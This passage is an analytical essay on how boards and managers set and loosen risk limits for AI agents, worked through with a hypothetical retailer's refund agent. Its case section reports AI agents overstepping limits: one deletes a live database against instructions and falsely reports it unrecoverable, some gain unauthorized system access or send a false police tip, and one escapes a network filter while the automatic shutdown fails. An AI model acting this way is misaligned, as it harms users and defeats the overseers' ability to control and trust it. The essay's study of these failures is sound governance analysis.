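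The retailer may gain more from contract terms that help it prevent a loss. Evans and colleagues recommend audit rights, clear liability provisions and an obligation to notify customers of changes. Two weeks' notice of a model update would let the retailer test the new version on old claims before any customer encounters it. If that test prevented one two-day fault, the retailer would save 120,000 dollars even with the daily cap in place, which is two and a half times the most the supplier would have to pay.

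## How do competition, incentives and past failures move the limits?

Law and contracts leave the size of most limits to the company, so other pressures can change them. The retailer's board may approve a daily cap of 60,000 dollars after studying the loss estimates. If a rival then starts paying refunds in seconds, managers have a reason to ask for a higher cap, even though the agent is no safer than before.

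### Rivals and the cost of waiting

In IBM's survey of senior AI leaders, 71 percent believed their organization risked falling behind competitors in AI transformation, and 75 percent said governance, risk or compliance delayed action by AI. An executive could cite those answers to argue for looser limits, but some of the delays may have prevented bad actions. The answers also don't show that companies loosened their limits.

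Fear of delay can be reasonable. Suppose engineers need three months to test whether the refund agent's cap works. If the cap doesn't work, a two-day fault costs the retailer 667,000 dollars instead of 120,000. At one fault every two years, launching without a working cap adds about 68,000 dollars to the expected loss over those three months. If the agent saves 30,000 dollars a month, waiting costs 90,000, so launching now looks better on average, but the retailer would accept a 12 percent chance of a fault during the test. It could also give the agent only a tenth of the claims until the engineers finish. It would forgo about 81,000 dollars of savings, but the same uncapped fault would cost about 67,000 dollars instead of 667,000.

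Managers may also treat their rivals' adoption as evidence that agents are safe. Suppose ten rivals have each run a refund agent for a year, and no serious fault has become public. If every serious fault became public, the rule of three would put the rate of such faults below 0.3 a year per agent. If only one in ten became public, the same record would be consistent with a rate of up to three a year per agent.

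Competition is a stronger reason to launch an agent early than to give it a high refund cap. A daily cap set above a busy day's total doesn't block any refunds on a normal day, so a retailer that keeps one gives up very little to its rivals.

AI developers have more to lose by slowing down alone than by slowing down together. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, and notes that agreement may be difficult. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from measures against a race to the bottom across the field, which it says require coordination between government and industry. Both companies still paused some work without an agreement, but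 Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither stopped altogether.

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose the head of customer service will receive a 20,000-dollar bonus if the agent handles all refunds for a year without a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault is 39 percent, so her bonus is worth 12,200 dollars on average. A two-day fault would cost the company 120,000 dollars with a daily cap of 60,000 dollars and 400,000 with a cap of 200,000, but her bonus is worth the same under either cap. If the loss comes out of another department's budget, she has no financial reason to prefer the lower cap, and the higher one will interrupt her staff less often.

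Paying the bonus later would help only a little. Even after two years, there is a 37 percent chance that no fault has occurred, in which case she would collect the full amount however badly the cap was set. The retailer would do better to judge her partly on what it can observe every month, such as whether the cap passes its tests and how quickly staff stop a simulated fault.

A project's sponsor can also make it hard to stop. IBM identified a group of AI leaders whose organizations reported stronger results. In that group, 96 percent said they stop or reduce investment in initiatives that fail to deliver, even when a senior executive sponsors them, compared with 46 percent of the other leaders. IBM asked about disappointing returns, not danger, but a sponsor who can keep an unprofitable agent running can probably also protect one with loose limits. Only 31 percent of all the leaders said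 clear thresholds for stopping AI initiatives were critical to success.

Fear of blame can instead lead organizations to accept less risk. ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 technology, data and security decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, commissioned by the software company Veeam. Forty percent worried about personal liability or other consequences from deploying autonomous AI, and 32 percent said regulatory pressure and accountability were already causing tension among executives. Veeam sells data protection, so it benefits from such worries, and the survey doesn't show what the worried respondents did. They might lower a limit, or they might collect more signatures, which protects only them. An executive who expects blame for overpayments but not for wrongful refusals may even prefer an agent that turns away honest customers.

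### How managers weigh a rare loss

Even a manager with no personal stake may not use a loss estimate as an analyst would. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared decision theory with how executives think about risk. It concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to probability estimates, that performance targets strongly affect their decisions, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Managers tend to pay more attention to how bad an outcome could be than to how likely it is. This research is decades older than AI agents, so applying it to decisions about them is an inference.

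An executive who ignores probability will react the same way to an uncapped fault that happens every two years as to one that happens every 20, although the first has an expected cost of 333,000 dollars a year and the second 33,000. This habit does less harm than usual with agents, because a cap limits each loss even if nobody estimates its probability. But the executive may also neglect ordinary errors, because none of them is alarming. Those errors cost the retailer 72,000 dollars a year, more than the 60,000 it can expect to lose from serious faults once the cap is in place.

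March and Shapira found that managers below target generally take more risk, so requests for looser limits may come when departments are missing their targets. If customer service is 100,000 dollars over budget in October, its head has a strong reason to ask whether clerks still need to approve large refunds. She might not have asked in a year when she met her budget, even though the agent's failure rate was the same. Small firms that miss their targets sometimes become more cautious instead, perhaps because another loss could put them out of business. A risk committee could still ask every manager who wants a higher limit how the department is doing against its targets.

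Managers distinguish between gambling and taking a risk they can influence. A list of safeguards may therefore reassure an executive that she is managing a risk, even if nobody has tested the safeguards.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Limits can also loosen without anyone deciding to change them. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers investigated the damage, found reasons to accept it, and saw the shuttle return safely. Over time, they came to treat it as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed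 the rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives, so stricter obedience would not have solved the problem.

All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. That record is consistent with a loss rate as high as 12 percent, by the same calculation used for the refund agent's clean record.

Vaughan's evidence also predates AI agents, but recent data from Anthropic suggest that people loosen their supervision as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many had probably moved from checking every step to watching for problems. That may be sensible with a coding agent whose work they can undo, but it would be riskier with an agent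 that sends money.

Anthropic trains models on simulated tasks and uses automated monitors to flag tasks that a model could cheat on. The company found that staff reviewers had dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026 it was also producing tasks faster than it could check them. These dismissals resemble what Vaughan described, although a heavy workload could explain them without any change in what reviewers considered normal.

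At the retailer, the limit might start to loosen when a duty manager raises the daily cap one busy Saturday. Nothing bad happens, so she does it again the next week. Each exception ends on Monday, as the policy requires, but the Saturday cap has in effect gone up. The payment software could count these exceptions and send the third in a month to the risk committee. The committee should then ask for evidence that would justify a higher cap, such as faster detection in drills, because three Saturdays without a problem are almost no evidence about rare faults.

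### Does a written appetite restrain anyone?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that risk appetite statements, which are supposed to resist such pressures, actually do so. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) argued that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He thought boards and regulators should see appetite as the result of a continuing process inside an organization, involving values as much as metrics. Enterprise risk management had instead followed "the logic of the audit trail", which favours what a company can document, and had failed to confront how organizations depend on one another. Power concluded that the security it offers is limited to certain circumstances at best and illusory at worst.

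Power's paper is an essay about banks and doesn't measure how often appetite statements fail. But the retailer could easily end up in the position he describes. It could have a signed appetite statement, a risk tier, an accepted residual risk and a green square in every quarterly report, while ten copies of the agent each have their own daily cap. Its documents might also not record that a thousand other retailers use the same model.

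Marshall et al. (2018), in *A futility, perversity and jeopardy critique of "risk appetite"*, object to the appetite metaphor. They argue that when a metaphor becomes dominant in an organization, people may accept its reasoning without examining it. For example, "appetite" suggests that whoever takes a risk will also bear it, which isn't true when a refund agent exposes a customer's address.

People who use these statements reply that they give others a basis for challenging management. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, says in its principles that a statement should help a firm's board, risk staff and internal auditors question management's recommendations. Suppose a manager wants the refund agent to read card numbers because it would settle claims faster. Without a statement, a risk officer has only her opinion to set against a forecast of savings. If the board's statement already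 rules out exposing payment data, the manager has to ask the board for an exception and explain why it is needed.

Power's critique and this reply are compatible. Airmic's *Risk appetite of something or nothing?*, a report of a talk he gave to the British risk managers' association, describes how he attacked empty statements but also stressed that boards need carefully edited information they can use in decisions. Whether a statement is empty depends on what people do with it. A board can check by asking which proposals the statement led managers to refuse or change in the past year, and which exceptions the board itself turned down. If there are none, managers may already be avoiding proposals that would fail, but more likely nobody consults the statement.

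### Four failures and the decisions that followed

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells tools for writing software, deleted a live database despite an instruction to leave it alone. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with the agent, and held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent wrongly reported that the records were unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored them and lost mainly time.

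He had described the episode on social media as it happened, and Replit's chief executive responded within days. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and offer a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit had replaced an instruction with a technical barrier for all its customers. Software engineers had separated development from live data for decades, so the failure revealed a missing standard precaution more than a new danger.

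Commonwealth Bank's failure involved a simpler system, a voice bot that answers customers' calls. In July 2025, the Australian bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors. It did not publish the cost of the mistake.

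The bank kept the bot but corrected its mistaken decision about staff. It could have prevented the problem with a limit, such as requiring call volume to stay below a stated level for six months, including a busy period, before cutting any jobs. Fortunately, some staff were still there to answer the calls.

Anthropic tightened its limits several times in 2026. In July, it reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to three real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. A testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external tests of this kind, briefly paused internal ones, and added a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect.

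Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, then described milder incidents on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Its models had, for example, worked around restrictions on data and submitted a form they should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Even so, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents.

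This response was broader than the one in the summer, although the harm was smaller. One plausible reason is that the internet connection in the July incidents was a mistake the company could correct. In October, the problem was what models did on ordinary websites, so closing an accidental connection would not have been enough. The drawback of the suspension is that evaluations without live websites are less like the work customers give to agents.

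OpenAI had also tightened its limits before its largest pause. In August, it announced a two-week halt to some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

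OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. The company delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said in a statement (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Customers want persistence, so the company was accepting a commercial cost to stay within its limit.

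OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This addresses the control that failed in September. But the 35 seconds start with the order, and in September about 18 minutes passed before an employee acknowledged the alert. A deployer that copies this control should measure the whole time from the agent's first bad action to its last.

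| Case | Limit before | Loss | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction to the agent | Mainly time; the user restored the data | Separate live databases, easier restoration, a planning mode |
| Commonwealth Bank, July 2025 | No published condition for cutting staff | No published figure; overtime, according to the union | The bank reversed 45 job cuts and kept the bot |
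| Anthropic, October 2026 | Restrictions that models worked around | Minimal, by the company's account | No live internet in internal evaluations |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Network filters and an automatic stop | No published figure; lost training time | A pause, then a central stop that acts within 35 seconds |

### Do companies respond to the lesson or the publicity?

None of these companies responded in proportion to the loss, and they had no reason to. The damage from a failure depends partly on luck, so a small loss may reveal the same problem with the system as a large one.

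The refund agent's cap shows how to work out a proportionate response to a fault. Suppose the retailer expects one serious fault every two years and gives that guess the same weight as two years of experience with one fault. If a fault then happens six months after launch, the combined record is two faults in two and a half years, or 0.8 a year. Under the board's tolerances, the highest acceptable cap falls from about 71,000 dollars a day to about 44,000. It falls by the same amount even if a clerk stops the fault after three refunds and the company loses 1,500 dollars. Most boards would never hear about that incident. If the same fault ran for two days and reached the newspapers, they might switch the agent off, although they would have learned no more about how often faults happen.

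Publicity may have influenced the AI developers, but the evidence is mixed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed a separate set of incidents involving government websites, which suggests a response to bad news. But OpenAI dates the pause from September 20, the day its model escaped and several days before the disclosure. If that date is right, the escape prompted the pause and only the announcement coincided with the publicity. Outside pressure is harder to rule out for the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, because the delay became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

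Anthropic tightened some limits before the July incidents, without a public incident forcing it to. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. But the company admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened. Some critics say developers wait for an embarrassing failure, and one, quoted by Fortune (2026), asked them to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". This criticism is fair about evaluations but too broad as a description of the company.

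When one company discloses a failure, it can also help others discover their own. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident led Anthropic to search about 141,000 test transcripts, where it found the three cases it reported in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the search missed and the company found only in August. Until then, Anthropic could not have tightened its limits in response to that incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A retailer that reads about a competitor's failure should search its own logs for the same fault before it changes its cap.

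These four cases cannot show how often companies act on failures that stay private, because outsiders learn mainly about the public ones. In IBM's October survey of employers in Europe and the Middle East, 40 percent of organizations where an AI incident had reached the board or senior executives changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Many of those incidents presumably never made the news, so the survey offers some evidence about private failures. A better estimate would require confidential records of failures and near misses, along with each company's limits before and after.

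If news coverage of a failure drives customers away, the lost sales are part of what the failure cost, so the retailer should raise its estimate of how severe the next one would be. But publicity alone is no reason to raise its estimate of how often faults occur.

Companies also have to decide when to relax a limit they tightened after a failure. According to KQED, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and Anthropic set a similar condition for restoring internet access. Outsiders can't easily check a company's confidence, and the company may become confident sooner when a rival is about to release a product. The retailer could instead set a measurable condition on the day it lowers the cap. It could restore the old cap only after engineers have reproduced and fixed the fault, and staff have stopped the agent within an hour in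 ten unannounced drills.

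## Can leaders without technical training set these limits well?

At most companies, the people with the final say on conditions like these are not engineers. A sceptic could argue that they are bound to choose badly, because a sound limit depends on how likely the agent is to fail and most directors lack the technical knowledge to estimate that, so any number they approve is a guess.

The sceptic is probably right about what directors know. But a board can set some limits without knowing how likely a failure is, and it can get estimates from other people when it needs them. Technical knowledge also helps less with rare failures than the sceptic assumes.

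### A cap needs less than a probability

The retailer's daily cap of 60,000 dollars limits the cost of a two-day fault to 120,000 dollars, however often such faults happen. The board still needs to estimate how often they happen to decide whether the agent is worth having, but a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the agent saves 360,000 dollars a year in wages and its ordinary mistakes cost 72,000, leaving 288,000. The agent then loses money on average only if serious faults happen more than 2.4 times a year with the cap, or more than once every 28 months without it.

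The difference matters because the retailer can check the higher rate much sooner. If the capped agent runs for 15 months without a fault, the retailer can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the agent pays for itself. Reaching the same confidence in the uncapped agent would take almost seven years without a fault. The board still needs a better estimate of how often faults occur to decide whether it can tolerate a single bad year, but it doesn't need one to decide whether to keep the agent.

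A cap requires someone to know everything the agent can reach. Suppose the vendor's software treats refunds and gift cards as one permission, and the cap counts only refunds. The agent could then issue gift cards without limit, and directors would not learn this from the risk report. To test the cap, the board could have an engineer from another team log in as the agent and try to give away money by every route except a refund. A director needs no technical training to understand that the tester issued $200,000 in gift cards. But she has to know that such a test is possible, and she depends on the tester's skill.

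### Telling a good estimate from a bad one

Boards already rely on estimates that directors could not produce themselves, such as an actuary's figure for pension liabilities. The retailer's board can likewise ask its engineers to estimate how often the agent will have a serious fault, but the board then has to judge whether that estimate is sound.

A director without technical training can catch some bad estimates by using arithmetic to check whether they contradict each other. Suppose an engineer says that a serious fault will happen about once in ten years. When asked separately about model updates, the engineer says that the developer releases five a year and that perhaps one in ten will cause a serious fault. Those answers imply a serious fault every two years. The director can't tell from this which figure is right, but she can see that the engineer doesn't have a reliable estimate.

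The engineer's confidence would not have revealed the problem. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman had shown that professionals often make confident mistakes. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only where events follow predictable patterns and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler set similar conditions for learning from experience in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

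Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met the conditions for skilled intuition. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Kahneman, by contrast, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he understood each one, even after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

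People can learn from experience even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players never know the next card, but over thousands of hands they learn which bets tend to pay. A refund clerk can learn to spot forged receipts if somebody tells her which ones were forged. An engineer can learn to predict whether a change in permissions will work, because she can try it within minutes. She gets far less practice at predicting bad model updates. At five updates a year, she would see 50 in a decade, and the developer would have changed its methods several times by then.

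Engineers are better placed than directors to judge what an agent can access and whether its controls work, but they may be little better at estimating how often a rare fault will occur.

Statistical training does not remove the problem. In an early study that Kahneman and Klein describe, experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes by intuition and chose poorly, even though they knew the rules that would have given them better answers. The researchers advised people to calculate sample sizes instead. A retailer planning a pilot should also calculate its sample size, even if its data scientist feels sure that 2,000 claims will be enough.

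Training has modestly improved people's forecasts. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed forecasters through four years of tournaments on world events. Less than an hour of training improved their accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Those questions had clear answers that researchers could score fairly soon, but if a fault happens only every few years, a forecaster may have left the job before anyone can score the forecast.

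### Do expert directors help?

In PwC's survey, 71 percent of directors listed AI among the skills their board needed to improve. An obvious remedy is to appoint a director with technical experience. Weill, Apel and colleagues (2019) found in *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* that large American companies with at least three directors who understood digital business grew faster and earned higher returns than others. But successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors, and high profits do not show that a board sets sensible limits.

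Banks offer a closer comparison, because their boards had long been approving risk limits when the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which banks had taken too much risk. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. By contrast, Hau and Thum (2009) found in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* that, among 29 large German banks, those whose boards had less financial experience had larger losses.

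Both results are plausible. Directors who did not understand mortgage securities could approve them without seeing the danger, and those who understood them could recognize the danger and still decide that the profit was worth it. Expertise helps directors estimate the risk, but it does not settle how much loss a company should accept. An engineer on the retailer's board might ask better questions about the refund agent and still vote for a higher cap than her colleagues.

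The Senior Supervisors Group, which brought together bank supervisors from seven countries, found more basic failures in its review of the crisis, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). Some boards and senior managers had failed to set an acceptable level of risk, measure the risk they were taking and stay within that level. Some firms had also given risk takers more status and influence than the staff responsible for controlling risk. A board can correct both failures without understanding the mathematics of a mortgage security or how a language model works.

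### Predicting what an agent will do

Directors also have to imagine how an agent will use the authority they give it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people do this. In January 2025, the researchers recruited 300 American adults through Prolific, a paid research platform. The participants made nine economic decisions, such as how many tokens to bet or to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, an AI model, made when instructed to decide on a user's behalf. Predictions within 10 percent earned a bonus.

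The participants expected the model to behave much as they did. In one bet, they staked 32 of 100 tokens on average and predicted that the model would stake 36, but it staked 12. In another bet with better odds, they staked 92 of 200 and predicted 97, while the model staked 123. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's.

Participants also projected their own preferences onto the model, so people who gambled more expected it to gamble more. Those who had used AI more were no more accurate. A careful head of customer service might make the same mistake by assuming that the refund agent will grow suspicious the tenth time it receives the same story, as she would.

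He and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how people decide whether to delegate to an AI system. In their model, people who overestimate how closely the system shares their preferences delegate too many decisions. Improving the system can even leave them worse off, if they start to trust it before it is good enough to justify that trust.

The experiment has limits as a guide to how boards decide. It used GPT-4o, now an old model, and had it answer without working through the problem first. Participants never saw the model perform a task, whereas a director can ask for test results. He and colleagues expect that newer models may come closer to what people predict, but they think people's habit of projecting their own preferences is more likely to last.

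*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) examined whether people can choose the better of two agents. Its 267 participants were also American adults from Prolific, not recruited as executives. Each participant made 13 choices between two lotteries, then wrote instructions describing their preferences. One agent received the choices and the other received the instructions. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Participants picked one agent to make decisions that could affect a cash bonus, then made 13 new choices themselves, which Ellis and Huang compared with the agents' predictions.

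The agent given the past choices predicted 74 percent of new choices correctly, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71 percent. Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 percent had picked that agent, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

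Despite this result, people may have some insight into which agent suits them. Fewer than 200 participants remained after Ellis and Huang set aside the ties, so the true share could plausibly be from about 49 to 63 percent. With only 13 questions, luck probably also decided which agent counted as better for some people. Still, a director who chooses between two vendors' refund agents after watching a demonstration has little reason to trust her preference. She can ask both vendors to process the same 2,000 old claims, then have clerks compare the mistakes.

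### What AI developers have written down

If technical knowledge were all that boards lacked to set clear limits, AI developers should have the clearest ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an AI researcher before he ran the company, and researchers hold many senior posts at its rivals. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. One criterion was whether a company stated its tolerance for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. To earn full marks, a company had to state the most risk it would accept in every area, express it as severity multiplied by probability, and explain how it had chosen that level.

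No company scored above 22 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) had applied nearly the same criteria to five of those companies in July.

| Developer | Stated risk tolerance, July 2025 | Stated risk tolerance, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 16% |
| xAI | 57% | 13% |
| Magic | Not scored | 9% |
| Amazon | Not scored | 7% |
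| Anthropic | 7% | 7% |
| G42 | Not scored | 7% |
| Microsoft | Not scored | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | 4% |
| Cohere | Not scored | 3% |
| Naver | Not scored | 3% |
| NVIDIA | Not scored | 3% |

xAI's fall looks dramatic, but the scores are not strictly comparable. In July a company got credit for covering most risks, and in December it had to cover all of them. xAI had also replaced its draft policy in August. The final version named a level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or over 1 billion dollars in damage, but gave no tolerance for losing control of an AI system.

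Meta earned the top score for describing specific outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither OpenAI nor any other company said what chance of such harm it would accept. The retailer's board would be equally vague if it said it wanted to avoid losing 500,000 dollars in a year but left out the 1 percent chance it would accept.

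Later documents have not filled this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, describes each company's current wording but gives no comparable scores. Anthropic's newer compliance framework refers to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the threshold in California's law. Anthropic reviews qualitative tiers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in May but kept its earlier policy as the foundation. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published no safety framework of their own. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous threshold.

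The low scores suggest that technical leadership is not enough to produce a clear risk tolerance, but they do not show that these companies' leaders are incapable of setting one. Stelling and colleagues assessed only published policies, and they acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise against publishing a number that its executives use privately. The risk of a catastrophe is also harder to estimate than the risk of a mistaken refund.

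Aviation handles the problem by having the regulator set the tolerance and manufacturers show that their designs meet it. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should also set the tolerance for advanced AI, through a democratic process, because society bears the risk. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the retailer, whose directors can decide how much of the company's own money to risk but have less authority to accept the risk that the agent exposes a customer's address.

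### Remedies and the evidence for them

Independent challenge has some of the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) ranked American bank holding companies by the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that ranked higher before the financial crisis had less tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. The study cannot prove that a strong risk officer caused these results, because cautious banks may have been more willing to pay for one.

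Few AI developers describe such a role. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented in detail a position like a chief risk officer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of experts recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. The retailer could take a milder step and let executives overrule the risk officer only in writing, with a copy to the board. The directors would then know about the disagreement and, if they could not settle it themselves, could hire an outsider to examine it.

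Written forecasts would help the board learn whose estimates to trust. Each month, the engineer and the head of customer service could each write down a range for the next month's mistaken payments, the busiest day's refunds and the time staff will take to stop a simulated fault. They should be 90 percent sure that each result will fall inside its range. About 18 of a person's first 20 results should then do so. If only 12 do, that person is overconfident, and the board should treat their other estimates with more caution.

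Scoring forecasts works poorly for rare faults. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a serious fault at 1 percent a month and another puts it at 5 percent. A year without a fault is only 1.6 times as likely if the first engineer is right as if the second is, so the board would learn very little about which of them to believe. Someone who forecasts ordinary errors well may be no better than anyone else at forecasting bad updates.

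Lay directors can make better use of what they know if they start with a ruinous outcome and work backwards to what could cause it. British regulators began requiring banks to do this after the financial crisis, in exercises called reverse stress tests. Suppose the retailer would breach the terms of its bank loan if it lost 3 million dollars. With the daily cap in place, mistaken refunds would take 50 days to cause that loss, and somebody would almost certainly notice before then. But if the agent can also change prices on the website, it could lose that much in one busy weekend. The directors can remove that permission without estimating how often the agent would misuse it.

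Klein developed a related exercise called the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, found that the premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticizing it. Lower confidence helps a team that started out overconfident, but the study did not show that people's estimates became more accurate. Both exercises can miss a danger that nobody in the room thinks of, which is a reason to include an engineer who knows the agent's permissions.

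Directors may find it easier to show how much risk they would accept by choosing between outcomes than by describing it. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent could predict a person's later choices from two well-chosen decisions about as well as from written instructions. The retailer could ask each director whether to spend 100,000 dollars a year on extra checks or accept a 10 percent chance of losing 600,000. The expected loss is 60,000 dollars, so a director who would pay for the checks is willing to give up at least 40,000 dollars a year, on average, to avoid the larger loss. The finance department would learn more from a few such answers than from the word "cautious". The directors would still have to reconcile their answers, which the people in the experiment did not have to do.

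The argument for limits that expire is based more on reasoning than on data. If a cap lapses after six months, someone has to justify it again, which should help when the agent, its model or its work has changed. But each review is also a chance to loosen the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments in new versions of their policies without clearly explaining why. The retailer can reduce this risk by having clerks go back to approving refunds if nobody renews the 60,000-dollar cap, and by requiring anyone who wants a higher cap to show what has improved since the last decision.

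### What a lay board can decide

| Decision or estimate | What the board can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How much loss to accept for faster service | Decide | Directors answer for the company's money and aims |
| Which harms to rule out | Decide, after hearing from the people at risk | This is a judgement about values |
| The largest loss the company could survive | Decide, with the finance department | The accounts and loan terms supply most of the evidence |
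| What the agent can reach | Supervise | An independent tester can try to exceed its permissions |
| Whether the cap and the stop work | Supervise | Drills give a clear result |
| How often the agent makes ordinary mistakes | Supervise | Clerks can recheck a random sample |
| How often a model update will cause a serious fault | Plan for a wide range | There are too few updates to learn from |
| When a new kind of attack will appear | Plan for a wide range | Attackers change their methods |
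| How likely many companies' agents are to fail together | Plan for a wide range | The record is too short |

Nobody, with or without technical training, can yet calibrate the estimates in the last three rows. A board that asks for a single number will probably get one stated with more confidence than the evidence supports. It would do better to ask how well the limit would work if the estimate were badly wrong.

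The refund agent's 60,000-dollar cap would break the board's tolerances if serious faults happened three times a year, a rate the retailer cannot rule out after one clean year. The directors could spend months asking engineers for a better estimate of the fault rate and still not get one. They would gain more by paying for faster detection. If staff stopped each fault within an hour instead of two days, each would cost about 14,000 dollars at the agent's usual pace, and the retailer would lose less than 250,000 dollars even in a year with 12 faults. The board can approve that spending without technical training, and unannounced drills will show whether staff can stop faults that quickly.
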